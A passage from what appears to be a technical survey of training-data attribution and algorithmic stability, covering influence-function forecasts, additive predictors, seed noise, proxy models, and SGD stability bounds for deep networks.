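$$f_1(w) = 7 - 5w, \qquad f_2(w) = 2 + 0.001\,\sin\big(10{,}000\,(w-1)\big).$$

A natural predictor that takes little compute is the tangent line at $w = 1$. Its slope is the influence function, the derivative of the model's output with respect to the data weights.

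Under $f_1$, removing the example raises the loss from 2 to 7, so training is very unstable. But the slope is $-5$ everywhere, so the tangent correctly predicts 7. Under $f_2$, the loss stays between 1.999 and 2.001, and removing the example changes it by about 0.0003, so training is very stable. But the slope at $w=1$ is 10, so the tangent predicts a loss of $-8$, which is impossible for a language model.

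Stability is therefore not necessary for a good forecast, and it does not guarantee that a forecast from the derivative will be good. For $f_2$, it supports the cruder forecast that little will change, but that is not enough to rank documents by their effects.

Gradient descent can behave like $f_1$. Suppose we leave an example out of one training step, so the parameters afterwards differ slightly from those of the actual run. Each later step $t$ multiplies this difference by approximately $I - \eta_t H_t$, where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. If the loss were exactly quadratic, $H_t$ would not depend on the parameters, and multiplying the initial difference by all these factors would give the final difference exactly, however large it became. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so this calculation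 becomes less accurate as the two runs separate.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training. They tested a version of the formula adapted to AdamW, the optimizer used to train most current language models, by comparing its predictions with the results of actual retraining. For GPT-2, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.73 to 0.84 when they cut the learning rate tenfold. For a small handwritten-digit classifier, a hundredfold cut raised it from 0.21 to 0.79.

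### Smoothness in the data weights

The tangent forecast works if the slope stays nearly constant between the actual dataset and the changed one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, borrow the standard definition of this property from optimization theory. With $w$ now listing the weights of all examples, $f$ is smooth at $w$ with constant $\gamma$ if

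$$\|\nabla f(w) - \nabla f(w')\| \le \gamma\,\|w - w'\| \quad\text{for all } w'.$$

Adding up the slope along the straight line from $w$ to $w'$ turns this into a limit on the forecast error:

$$\big|f(w') - f(w) - \nabla f(w)\cdot(w'-w)\big| \le \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w'-w\|^2.$$

Removing $k$ examples changes $k$ weights by 1 each, so the forecast is off by at most $\gamma k/2$. The constant $\gamma$ is 0 for $f_1$ and 100,000 for $f_2$. Uniform stability bounds the change in the output, while smoothness bounds the error in the forecast of that change.

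Nobody can check every $w'$, so Engstrom and colleagues define a quantity that takes only three training runs. They pick a direction $v$ in which to change the data and a small step $h$, and compute

$$\frac{\big|f(w+2hv) - 2f(w+hv) + f(w)\big|}{h^2}.$$

This compares the slope between the first two runs with the slope between the last two. They call the quantity metasmoothness, although a lower value means smoother training. The value depends on the step size $h$. For $f_2$ with $h = 0.1$, it is at most 0.4, because a ripple 0.001 high barely changes the slopes between runs spaced that far apart. A second version ranges from $-1$ to 1, with higher values meaning smoother training. It measures whether each network parameter moves in the same direction in both steps, giving more weight to parameters that move further.

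Engstrom and colleagues applied this score to a small image classifier, changing the pixels of 1,000 training images rather than their weights. Standard training was not smooth. Widening the network, scaling down its outputs and moving its normalization layers ahead of the activation functions all made it smoother, with a slight loss of accuracy. A developer who expects questions about the data can choose a smoother procedure before training. This doesn't help with a model already trained in the standard way, because the smoother procedure would have produced a different model.

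The length of training also matters. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, and scored each block of training text by the derivative of the final loss with respect to that block. In a model with 86 million parameters, the running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step as they worked backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps, 0.4% compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot represent numbers much above $10^{38}$, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed.

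Reweighting a block of text cannot change a loss by anything like $10^{52}$, so a slope that steep must level off or reverse almost at once, as it does in $f_2$. Capping the derivative made the scores finite but not useful. Their rank correlation with the results of retraining was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, which Lee and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. When they asked only about data in the next 100 steps, using a model with 152 million parameters, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Ilyas and Engstrom's method MAGIC, which a later section describes, also depends on the training procedure being smooth enough.

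### The limits of additive predictors

Most predictors assign each training example a number and add up the numbers for the examples that remain. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how well the best such predictor can do. In their setting, each example enters the training set independently with probability $p$, and $f$ is the model's output averaged over training noise.

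Any such $f$ is a sum of uncorrelated terms, one for each group $G$ of examples. There is a constant, a term for each single example, a term for the interaction within each pair, and so on. Write $\hat f_G$ for the size of group $G$'s term. An additive predictor can match the constant and the single-example terms but none of the interactions, so its smallest possible error is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(w) - \theta_0 - \textstyle\sum_i \theta_i w_i\big)^2\Big] = \sum_{|G|\ge 2} \hat f_G^{\,2}.$$

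Suppose a training set includes each of two copies of a document independently with probability one half, and the model can output a fact ($f=1$) if it trained on at least one copy and cannot otherwise ($f=0$). Let $w_i$ be 1 if copy $i$ is included and 0 if not. The additive predictor of $f$ with the smallest mean squared error is $0.25 + 0.5w_1 + 0.5w_2$. For zero, one and two copies it gives 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25, while the true values are 0, 1 and 1, so it is always off by 0.25.

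Ilyas and Engstrom cite this work for the claim that no good additive predictor exists when training is not smooth, but the theorem is more conditional. It concerns only weights of 0 and 1, and its error comes entirely from interactions between examples. Training can therefore be rough and still additive. For example, $f_2$ can be arbitrarily rough between 0 and 1, but with one example there are only two possible datasets, and a straight line fits any two points. In that case the derivative is the wrong way to find the predictor's coefficients, and they would have to be fitted to the outputs of many retrained models, which runs into the first premise again. The bound in the previous subsection does show that a small $\gamma$ guarantees a nearly additive response close to the full dataset.

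Saunshi and colleagues also give a result in which stability does help. Train on a random subset $w$, then redraw part of the subset to get $w'$, with correlation $\rho$ between the two, and let $\bar h(\rho) = \mathbb{E}[f(w)f(w')]/\mathbb{E}[f(w)^2]$ measure how well the outputs agree. Then interactions make up at most a share

$$\frac{1-\bar h(\rho)}{1-\rho^2}$$

of $\mathbb{E}[f(w)^2]$. If the output barely changes when much of the data does, an additive predictor has a small error. This is a form of average stability, and to that extent it supports the third premise. However, $\mathbb{E}[f(w)^2]$ includes the constant term, so a function that hardly varies passes easily, and the successful forecast may again be only that nothing much will change.

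In their experiments, the estimated share due to interactions was below 0.1 for almost half of the 1,000 test examples. Additive predictors did worst on examples where the models' outputs were nearly tied between two labels. Those are also the examples where changing the training data is most likely to change the answer.

### Prediction error and the random seed

As described earlier, prediction error splits into a reducible part and a part due to training noise. The split has no cross term because a forecast made from the data alone cannot depend on the random choices in a new run.

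Suppose removing a document raises the loss on a sentence by 0.03 on average, and the loss varies across training runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.05. A perfect forecast of the average would then typically differ from the result of a new run by about 0.05, which is more than the effect of removing the document.

Fixing the seed sets the noise term to zero and moves the variation into the function that the predictor has to match. For a fixed seed, the effect of the removal is the difference between two runs that share their random choices. If each output has standard deviation $\sigma$ over seeds, and the two outputs have correlation $c$, the variance of that difference is $2\sigma^2(1-c)$. When the removal hardly disturbs training, $c$ is close to 1 and the effect is close to 0.03 under every seed. When the removal disturbs training so much that the two outputs are uncorrelated,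 $c$ is 0 and the effect has a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the effects follow a bell curve, the removal would then lower the loss under about a third of the seeds, despite raising it on average. Each seed still has one definite answer, but a predictor can find it only by tracking how the removal changed that particular run. A later section covers the empirical question of how far real runs diverge.

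Averaging over runs can also make a rough function smooth. Suppose the ripple in $f_2$ starts at a random point of its cycle in each run. The ripples then cancel, and the average loss is 2 at every $w$. The slopes of the single runs average to the correct value of 0, but their standard deviation is about 7, so it would take about 500,000 runs to estimate the average slope to within 0.01. Even when the average counterfactual is smooth, it may be impossible to predict from the derivative of one run.

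Lee and colleagues found this problem in practice. Their rankings of individual text blocks predicted the results of retraining within a single run, but rankings of the same blocks from runs with other seeds, batch sizes or optimizers were almost unrelated, with correlations between $-0.01$ and 0.09. Patterns across whole families of data, such as worked examples or lists of arithmetic facts, did recur across runs. A derivative from one run may therefore be informative about a kind of data in general, even when its score for a particular document applies only to that run.

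Nondeterministic hardware adds some noise even with a fixed seed, but Deng and colleagues found this part of the error relatively small.

### Retraining small models instead

The second premise leaves out a method developers routinely use, training small proxy models with and without the data and extrapolating to the large one. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and measured their losses on six tests. Across the ten datasets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters closely tracked those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 175 times less compute. On some tests this held even when the small models answered no better than chance. For models trained with 370 times less compute, the correlation was weak on two of the six tests.

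The way the small model is trained matters too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of a web corpus using a model with 125 million parameters, and a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version looked better. They explain such reversals with a single gradient step. If $g$ is the gradient on the training data, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient on the validation data, and $H$ the curvature of the validation loss, the step changes that loss by approximately

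$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g.$$

Suppose the product $g_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ is 1 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while $g^\top H g$ is 10 for A and 2 for B. A lowers the loss more at a learning rate of 0.01 (by 0.0095 against 0.0079), but B lowers it more at 0.1 (by 0.07 against 0.05). Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxy models with a tiny learning rate, so that the $g_{\text{val}}\cdot g$ term dominates. With a tiny learning rate, their small model's ranking of 23 data recipes had a rank correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from billion-parameter models, each tuned for its own recipe.

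This is a good objection to the second premise. Smoothness in the data weights is not always necessary, because retraining a proxy doesn't require differentiating anything. But the forecast still relies on a regularity, which now has to hold across model sizes. Proxies also cannot be used to answer the single-run question, because a small model has no counterpart to the large model's particular initial weights. The strongest evidence is about whole datasets. When Khaddaj and colleagues scored individual training images on ImageNet, models up to 1,000 times smaller did almost as well as the large model (0.19 against 0.21 in rank correlation with retraining), but both correlations are low.

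### Large groups of examples

Another objection is that perfect stability would leave little to reason about, because the answer to every question about a single example would be "no effect". The developer might still care a great deal about the effect of a large group.

If "perfectly" means $\beta = 0$, groups of training examples have no effect either. With a more realistic $\beta$ of order $1/n$, the chaining bound from the previous section still allows a tenth of the data to have a large effect. The main question is then whether the small effects of individual examples add up.

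An example adapted from Saunshi and colleagues shows how the effects of removing single documents might fail to add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering correctly are 10 when all 20 related documents are in the training set, and fall by 1 for each document removed. Removing one document lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.99995 by about 0.00008. Ten times that is less than 0.001, but removing ten documents lowers the probability to 0.5. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for a model with a sharp threshold, the group's effect can exceed the sum of the single effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size. The log-odds in this example are exactly additive, so adding up the single effects on the log-odds correctly predicts the group's effect. Whether a training run is predictable can therefore depend on the measurement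 $\phi$.

Lee and colleagues continued training their larger model from a point where it was starting to learn two-step arithmetic, but left out an eighth of the text blocks. When they chose the omitted blocks at random, the model solved 148 of 200 test problems. When they left out worked examples instead, it solved none, although single worked examples had scored close to zero on average. Part of this effect may be due to format, because the test problems were laid out like the worked examples.

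### When the model generates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the cases so far, changing one example also changes the data that comes later. The model acts or answers, receives a reward, trains on the result and then produces the next round of data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model. *RL-IF* (2026) notes that earlier attribution methods cover only one round of this loop, and defines the effect of leaving out an example over several rounds.

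*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) separates two counterfactuals that are the same when the dataset is fixed. Replay trains the changed learner on the later data from the original run, while intervention lets it collect new data. If an early example directly lowers the model's final score by 1, but also raises the chance that the model later comes across a valuable example from 0.2 to 0.6, and that valuable example adds 5 to the score, then the early example's effect is $-1$ under replay. Its full effect, under intervention, is $-1 + 0.4\times 5 = +1$.

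Rege's general formula has the same two parts:

$$\text{effect under intervention} = \mathbb{E}[\text{effect under replay}] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\,F(c),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible later data, $\dot Q(c)$ is the rate at which the probability of $c$ changes with the early example's weight, and $F(c)$ is the final score after training on $c$. He proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even for a learner that chooses between two options only twice. He also proves that replay cannot recover the full effect in general, even with the results of replaying every possible sequence of later data. Two environments can agree on all of those results and still respond differently to a changed learner.

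An exception occurs when the learner influences later data only through its own actions and the probabilities of those actions are known. One can then reweight the original data by how much more or less likely the changed learner would have been to take the same actions, provided the original learner had some chance of taking any action the changed learner might take. Training a language model on fixed prompts with a fixed grader seems to meet these conditions. But the weights multiply over many rounds, so a few sequences of actions could dominate the estimate.

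In Rege's last case, replay does require stability. If the learning rate is small and the learner never becomes nearly certain of any action, the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate. With a fixed dataset, a large effect can be easy to forecast, as with $f_1$, but when the model generates its own data, even an exact replay forecast can get the sign wrong unless the change to the learner is small enough that the later data barely change.

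## Stability bounds for gradient descent and where they fail for deep networks

The kernel bound derived earlier applies to the exact minimizer of a convex objective. A large network has no unique minimizer, and its developers usually stop training before it reaches one. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, therefore analysed the training procedure itself, step by step. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which at step $t$ picks one example $z_{i_t}$ and moves the network's weights $\theta$ a short way in the direction that lowers its loss:

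$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(\theta_t; z_{i_t}).$$

### Two copies of one training run

Suppose one copy of the network is trained on $S$ and another on a neighbouring dataset $S'$. Both start from the same weights and use the same sequence of indices $i_t$, so they see the same example at every step except when $i_t$ selects the one position where the datasets differ. Let $\delta_t = \|\theta_t - \theta'_t\|$ be the distance between their weights, which starts at 0. As before, the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, so the norm of each gradient is at most $L$.

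If SGD picks the differing example, which happens with probability $1/n$, each copy moves by at most $\eta_t L$. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, and the distance grows by $2\eta_t L$.

At all other steps, the copies use the same example but compute its gradient at different weights. As in the earlier calculation for an example left out of one step, the change in distance depends on the curvature of the loss. In one dimension, with the loss $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$, a step multiplies the distance by $|1-\eta a|$. The distance shrinks if the curvature $a$ is between 0 and $2/\eta$, and stays the same if $a = 0$. It grows if the curvature is negative, as on a ridge between two valleys, or above $2/\eta$, where each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

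The general version uses two constants, $b$ and $\mu$. A loss is $b$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $b$ per unit of distance in the weights, and $\mu$-strongly convex if its curvature is at least $\mu > 0$ in every direction.

| Property of the loss | Step size | Largest factor on the distance in a shared step |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$-strongly convex and $b$-smooth | $\eta \le 1/b$ | $1 - \eta\mu$ |
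| Convex and $b$-smooth | $\eta \le 2/b$ | $1$ |
| $b$-smooth only | any | $1 + \eta b$ |

For a convex loss, shared steps never widen the gap. Averaging over the random order gives $\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le \mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + 2L\eta_t/n$. Adding this up over $T$ steps and multiplying by $L$, to turn distance into loss, gives

$$\beta_{\text{convex}} \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

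For a strongly convex loss, every shared step also shrinks the differences left over from earlier steps. With a constant step size the contributions form a geometric series, and the bound no longer depends on the length of training:

$$\beta_{\text{strongly convex}} \le \frac{2L^2}{\mu n}.$$

The gradients of a strongly convex loss grow without limit away from the minimum, so this version of SGD projects the weights back into a bounded region after each step, and $L$ is the largest gradient norm in that region. A penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ contributes $\mu = 2\lambda$, so the bound becomes $L^2/(\lambda n)$, which has the same form as the kernel bound for replacing one example. It holds even if SGD doesn't reach the minimizer.

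Hardt and colleagues define uniform stability using the loss averaged over the random choices in training, but they prove a stronger result. The two copies share their random choices, so the proof bounds the average size of the change in loss within a single run, and opposite changes under different seeds cannot cancel. If the bound is 0.02, then for any given test example, at most one run in ten can show a change in loss above 0.2.

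### The non-convex case

Without convexity, every shared step may multiply the distance by $1+\eta b$, and these factors compound. With $b = 1$ and a constant step size of 0.01, one pass over 50,000 examples allows growth by a factor of $1.01^{50{,}000}$, which is more than $10^{216}$. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* that the growth is polynomial in the number of steps $T$ only if the step sizes sum to roughly $\log T$. Non-convex proofs therefore usually require step sizes of at most $c/t$. Under such a schedule, a difference that appears at step $t$ grows by a factor of at most about $(T/t)^{bc}$ by step $T$.

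Differences that appear early still grow a great deal, so Hardt and colleagues add another observation. The copies are identical until SGD first picks the differing example, and the chance that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. If it does happen, the loss changes by at most 1, since they assume losses between 0 and 1. If it doesn't, the copies begin to separate only after step $t_0$, when the steps are already small. Together,

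$$\beta \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2L^2}{b(n-1)}\Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{bc}.$$

A later $t_0$ raises the chance of an early encounter but leaves less time for amplification. Choosing $t_0$ to balance the two gives

$$\beta_{\text{non-convex}} \le \frac{1 + 1/(bc)}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{bc+1}}\;T^{\frac{bc}{bc+1}}.$$

The random order is essential here. In full-batch gradient descent, every step uses all the data, so the differing example has an effect from the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for full-batch gradient descent on non-convex losses. Two runs that start on a ridge of the loss surface could end in different valleys because of one example.

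### Numbers for 50,000 examples

Take $n = 50{,}000$, $L = 1$, $c = 1$ and losses between 0 and 1, so that any bound of 1 or more is vacuous.

| Loss | Step size | Steps | Smoothness $b$ | Bound on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.01 | 50,000 (1 pass) | up to 200 | 0.02 |
| Convex | 0.1 | 5 million (100 passes) | up to 20 | 20 |
| Non-convex | $1/t$ | 5 million | 1 | 0.13 |
| Non-convex | $1/t$ | 5 million | 2 | 1.1 |
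| Non-convex | $1/t$ | 5 million | 10 | 29 |

In the convex rows, a constant step size gives a bound of $2L^2\eta$ times the number of passes. The number of examples cancels, so collecting more data doesn't improve the bound unless the step size or the number of passes comes down. If training shuffles the data before each pass, every pass contains exactly one step on the differing example. That step moves the copies apart by at most $2\eta L$ and the other steps don't widen the gap, so the bound holds for every order of the examples and not only on average. A step size proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ brings $\beta$ down to order $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed number of passes. With a suitably tuned step size, the guarantee from Hardt and colleagues is within a constant factor of the classical one for a single pass over convex problems, and it also covers many passes.

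In the non-convex rows, the bound depends heavily on $b$. At $b = 1$, the best $t_0$ is about 3,200 steps, and the chance that SGD uses the differing example that early is about 6%. At $b = 10$, the formula gives a best $t_0$ of 1.3 million steps, or 26 passes. If the data is shuffled, both copies have certainly used the differing example by then, so the delay that the proof relies on no longer helps. The bound is already vacuous at $b = 2$.

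### Comparing the assumptions with practice

Step sizes of $1/t$ shrink fast. By the end of the first pass in the example above, the step size is 0.00002. All 5 million step sizes add up to 16, and 11.4 of that comes from the first pass. With a constant step size of 0.1, the total would be 500,000. Ma and colleagues say practitioners rarely use this schedule because it trains slowly. When they trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, step sizes proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ gave faster training and better accuracy than $1/t$.

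The smoothness assumption fails even for tiny networks, such as one that predicts the product $uv$ of its two weights and has the loss $\tfrac12(uv-1)^2$. The curvature of this loss in $u$ is $v^2$, which is 1 at $v = 1$ and 100 at $v = 10$, so no single $b$ bounds the curvature for all weights. The gradient is also unbounded. Deeper networks multiply more weights together, so their curvature and gradients can grow even faster as the weights grow. Restricting the weights to a bounded region makes the constants finite, but they depend on the region and may be very large.

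Training for only a few passes is the easiest condition for a language model to meet, since developers usually train on most documents only a few times. With one pass and step sizes that shrink as $1/t$, the non-convex bound is 0.013 at $b = 1$ and 0.44 at $b = 10$. Near-copies weaken this advantage. If a notice appears a hundred times, chaining the bound across the copies makes it a hundred times larger.

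Some common practices improve the constants. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at rate $d$, changes the expansion factor to $1 + \eta(b - d)$, so shared steps contract only if $d$ exceeds $b$. At $b = 10$, a decay rate of 0.1 lowers the bound from 28.8 to 28.5. Hardt and colleagues also count gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient above a set length, as a way to enforce the constant $L$. Clipping limits how far a step can move the weights, but the proof also uses $L$ to bound how much the loss changes when the weights move, which clipping does not limit.

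The proof does not cover Adam, the basis of the AdamW optimizer mentioned earlier. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient, and it divides the first average by the square root of the second. Once the copies have separated, these averages differ too, so the copies no longer apply the same update to a shared example. The division also makes each weight move by roughly $\eta$ per step, however small its gradient. With a billion weights and $\eta = 0.0001$, one step can move the network by a distance of about 3, even if $L$ is small.

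Training can still be stable when a theorem's assumptions fail or its bound is vacuous. Hardt and colleagues trained several networks, then retrained each with the same seed after replacing one training example. They found that the distance between the two runs' weights grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allowed exponential growth, and concluded that their bounds are pessimistic. The section after next covers measurements of this kind.

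### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the condition $\eta \le 2/b$ fails even along the path that training takes, as Wang and Ma (2022) report in *Generalization Error Bounds for Deep Neural Networks Trained by SGD*. The sharpness of a network is the largest curvature of its training loss at the current weights. During gradient descent on deep networks, at any reasonable step size, the sharpness hovers just above $2/\eta$, the value at which the one-dimensional example switches from shrinking to expanding. Cohen and colleagues call this the edge of stability.

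A smaller constant step size therefore doesn't fix the non-convex proof. The sharpness settles near 20 at a step size of 0.1 and near 200 at 0.01. The training loss is an average of the losses on single examples, so its curvature cannot exceed the largest curvature among them, and $b$ must be at least about $2/\eta$. The factor $1 + \eta b$ in the proof is then at least about 3 at either step size, so ten shared steps would allow the distance to grow by a factor of about 59,000.

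"Stability" can also refer to the optimizer, which is stable near a minimum if a small displacement of the weights dies out over later steps on the same data. Algorithmic stability concerns a change in the data, and neither property implies the other. For example, gradient descent on $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$ with $a > 2/\eta$, where $a$ does not depend on the dataset, diverges identically on $S$ and $S'$, so $\beta = 0$ even though the optimizer is unstable. Conversely, when a loss has two minima and one example determines which of them training converges to, the optimizer is stable near each minimum, but replacing that example can change the model completely.

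The two notions interact because the factor $|1 - \eta a|$ that multiplies displacements at each step also multiplies the distance between the copies once they differ. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a curvature of 210, the distance along that direction grows by 10% per step, or nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. But the curvature of a real network changes as the weights move, so the oscillations and the distance may not keep growing at that rate.

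Wang and Ma respond by bounding the generalization gap without using stability. Their bounds depend on the size of the weights and the losses recorded during training, require only that the network's outputs be bounded, and are non-vacuous in experiments. They help little with questions about missing data, because a small gap limits only the average effect of replacing one training example.

### Kinks, local curvature and gradients

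Networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output $\max(0, x)$, are not smooth, because their loss has kinks where the gradient jumps. Bassily and colleagues extended the stability analysis of SGD to convex losses with kinks in 2020, as Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*. The two-copy argument shows what the kinks cost. If $g$ and $g'$ are the two copies' gradients on a shared example, the step changes the squared distance to

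$$\delta^2 - 2\eta\,(g - g')\cdot(\theta - \theta') + \eta^2\|g - g'\|^2.$$

Convexity guarantees only that the middle term does not increase the distance. For a smooth loss with $\eta \le 2/b$, the middle term is also large enough to cancel the last one. With kinks it may be zero, and the squared distance can grow by $4\eta^2L^2$ at every step. Over $T$ steps of shuffled training this gives

$$\beta \le 2\eta L^2\big(\sqrt T + T/n\big).$$

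For one pass over 50,000 examples at step size 0.01, the bound rises from 0.02 for smooth losses to 4.5 without the smoothness assumption. Reducing it to 0.02 would require a step size of about 0.00004. The result still requires convexity, so it does not cover transformers or ReLU networks with more than one trained layer.

Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) instead derived bounds that, according to Chen and colleagues, depend on the data and involve local curvature. In the table above, lowering the curvature constant from 10 to 1 reduces the bound for 5 million steps from 29 to 0.13, which indicates how much such a change could help. But Ma and colleagues list Kuzborskij and Lampert's result among those that need $1/t$ step sizes. El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, count it among the analyses whose bounds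 typically become vacuous once the number of steps far exceeds the number of examples. The result is about SGD, so it would not apply to Adam even for a language model trained in a single pass.

Chen and colleagues come closer to current practice by analysing SGD with clipped or normalized gradients, including versions with batches and momentum, on smooth non-convex losses. They also allow heavy-tailed gradient noise, whose variance may be infinite. Their conclusion is weaker, however, because their notion of stability compares the gradients of the loss at the two learned models, and their bounds concern the length of the average gradient on new data. A short gradient means that the model is near a flat point of the true loss. Two models at different minima can both have gradients close to zero on every example and still answer some questions differently. The theorem therefore would not show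 how removing a document changes a model's output, even if it covered Adam.

### Very wide networks

If a network is wide enough and its weights have the right scale, training barely changes any single weight. The output is then almost linear in the change:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the initial weights. A loss that is convex in the prediction is convex in the weights of this linear model, so the convex two-copy bound applies to it. The linear model is also a kernel method. The similarity of two inputs is $k(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$, known as the neural tangent kernel, and with a penalty on the weights the kernel bound from the earlier section applies as well.

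Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, shows how quickly networks approach this limit as they get wider. For deep feedforward networks with smooth activation functions, and weights within a fixed distance of their initial values, the curvature of the output shrinks like one over the square root of the width. A network a hundred times as wide is therefore about ten times closer to linear. Cayci also proves uniform stability for stochastic Gauss–Newton, a training method that rescales each step using estimated curvature. The bound tightens with width. The result applies to regression and requires suitable damping and learning rates, and a kernel that doesn't treat different inputs as nearly the same.

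Cayci's theorem proves uniform stability for multi-layer networks, but only in a regime where the layers learn almost no new representations. The initial random weights fix which inputs count as similar, and training cannot adapt that measure to the data. A language model is useful largely because of representations it learns from text, so the regime describes it poorly. The theorem also does not cover attention or Adam, although Gauss–Newton resembles Adam in rescaling its steps by quantities that depend on the data seen so far.

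### Momentum

Training with momentum moves the weights along a decaying sum of past gradients instead of the latest one. The momentum parameter $m$ is the fraction of the old sum that survives each step. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training and make it less stable. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved that for smooth convex losses the damage is limited. Their measure is an averaged form of parameter stability, the expected squared distance between weights learned from random neighbouring datasets. For the standard form of momentum,

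$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta'_{t+1}\|^2 \le \Big(\frac{2(1+m)^2}{(1-m)^3} + \frac{t}{(1-m)^2 n}\Big)\,\frac{8e\,b\,\eta^2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{emp}}(\theta_k)].$$

The sum on the right contains the training losses along the way, so a model that fits its data quickly gets a smaller bound. The theorem does not need a Lipschitz constant.

Momentum raises the bound on the distance by a factor of at most order $1/(1-m)^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for the common setting $m = 0.9$. Part of this increase comes from larger steps, because with $m = 0.9$ each gradient eventually moves the weights ten times as far. Dividing $\eta$ by ten compensates for the larger steps. If the training losses stay the same, the bound is then 4.9 times higher than without momentum after one pass and 1.3 times higher after 100 passes.

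The restriction to averages is important because convexity doesn't guarantee uniform stability when the optimizer uses momentum. Lei and colleagues discuss a result by Attia and Koren on Nesterov's accelerated method, a full-batch form of momentum whose momentum parameter rises towards 1. On a specially constructed convex problem, the method's uniform stability parameter grows at least exponentially with the number of steps. For the stochastic version with any momentum schedule, the averaged measure grows at most polynomially. Momentum is part of Adam, but this theorem covers neither Adam's division by gradient size nor any network with a non-convex loss.

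### Homogeneous networks

Ma and colleagues relax the $1/t$ schedule for non-convex networks. A network is $H$-homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^H$. A plain ReLU network with three layers and no bias terms, for example, is 3-homogeneous. In two-class classification only the sign of the output counts, so the prediction depends on the direction of the weight vector and not on its length. Ma and colleagues follow the two copies' directions on the unit sphere, where a step of size $\eta_t$ has the effective size

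$$\tilde\eta_t = \eta_t\,\|\theta_t\|^{H-2}.$$

For $H = 3$, the effective step is the actual step times the length of the weight vector. The loss is zero for a correct answer and equal to the size of the output for a wrong one, so shrinking the weights lowers it. If the length falls like $1/\sqrt t$, then actual steps of $1/\sqrt t$ give effective steps of $1/t$, and the earlier proof applies again on the sphere.

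The weights shrink steadily only if some loss remains. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that the labels are noisy and that the training loss never drops below half the lowest loss achievable on new data. This excludes networks that fit even the noisy training labels almost perfectly. The assumption is hard to avoid, since a network that violates it has a generalization gap of at least half that lowest loss.

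The resulting bound is proportional to $T^{m_1/(m_1+1)}/n$, where the constant $m_1$ is at least 4. Ignoring other constants, it stays below 1 only up to about $n^{1/m_1}$ passes through the data, or at most 15 for 50,000 examples. The networks covered by the theorem include fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, which can have normalized layers before the last few layers. A standard transformer is not homogeneous, because attention passes its scores through an exponential, so doubling the weights does not multiply the output by a fixed power of two. The proof also depends on the plain SGD update, and the theorem only establishes that suitable schedules exist.

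### Minimum-norm ReLU networks

The two-copy method always relies on the distance between weights, but networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. El Harzli and colleagues avoid comparing weights. They study fully connected ReLU networks that fit every training label exactly and have the smallest weights among all networks that do so. They treat this as an idealization of very long training, so their analysis does not include the number of steps. Their definition of stability applies to the output on a random input and allows a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability.

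El Harzli and colleagues prove that stability in the early layers carries through to the output if the next weight matrix is close to rank one. Such a matrix passes on essentially one number per input. The sign of that number decides the prediction, and the later layers can only rescale it. The number also cannot be close to zero, because the later layers would then need large weights to produce an output of 1 or $-1$, and the network has the smallest weights possible. So a small change in the number leaves the prediction nearly the same. If the matrix is not close to rank one, later layers can destroy the stability, and they construct a network where this happens.

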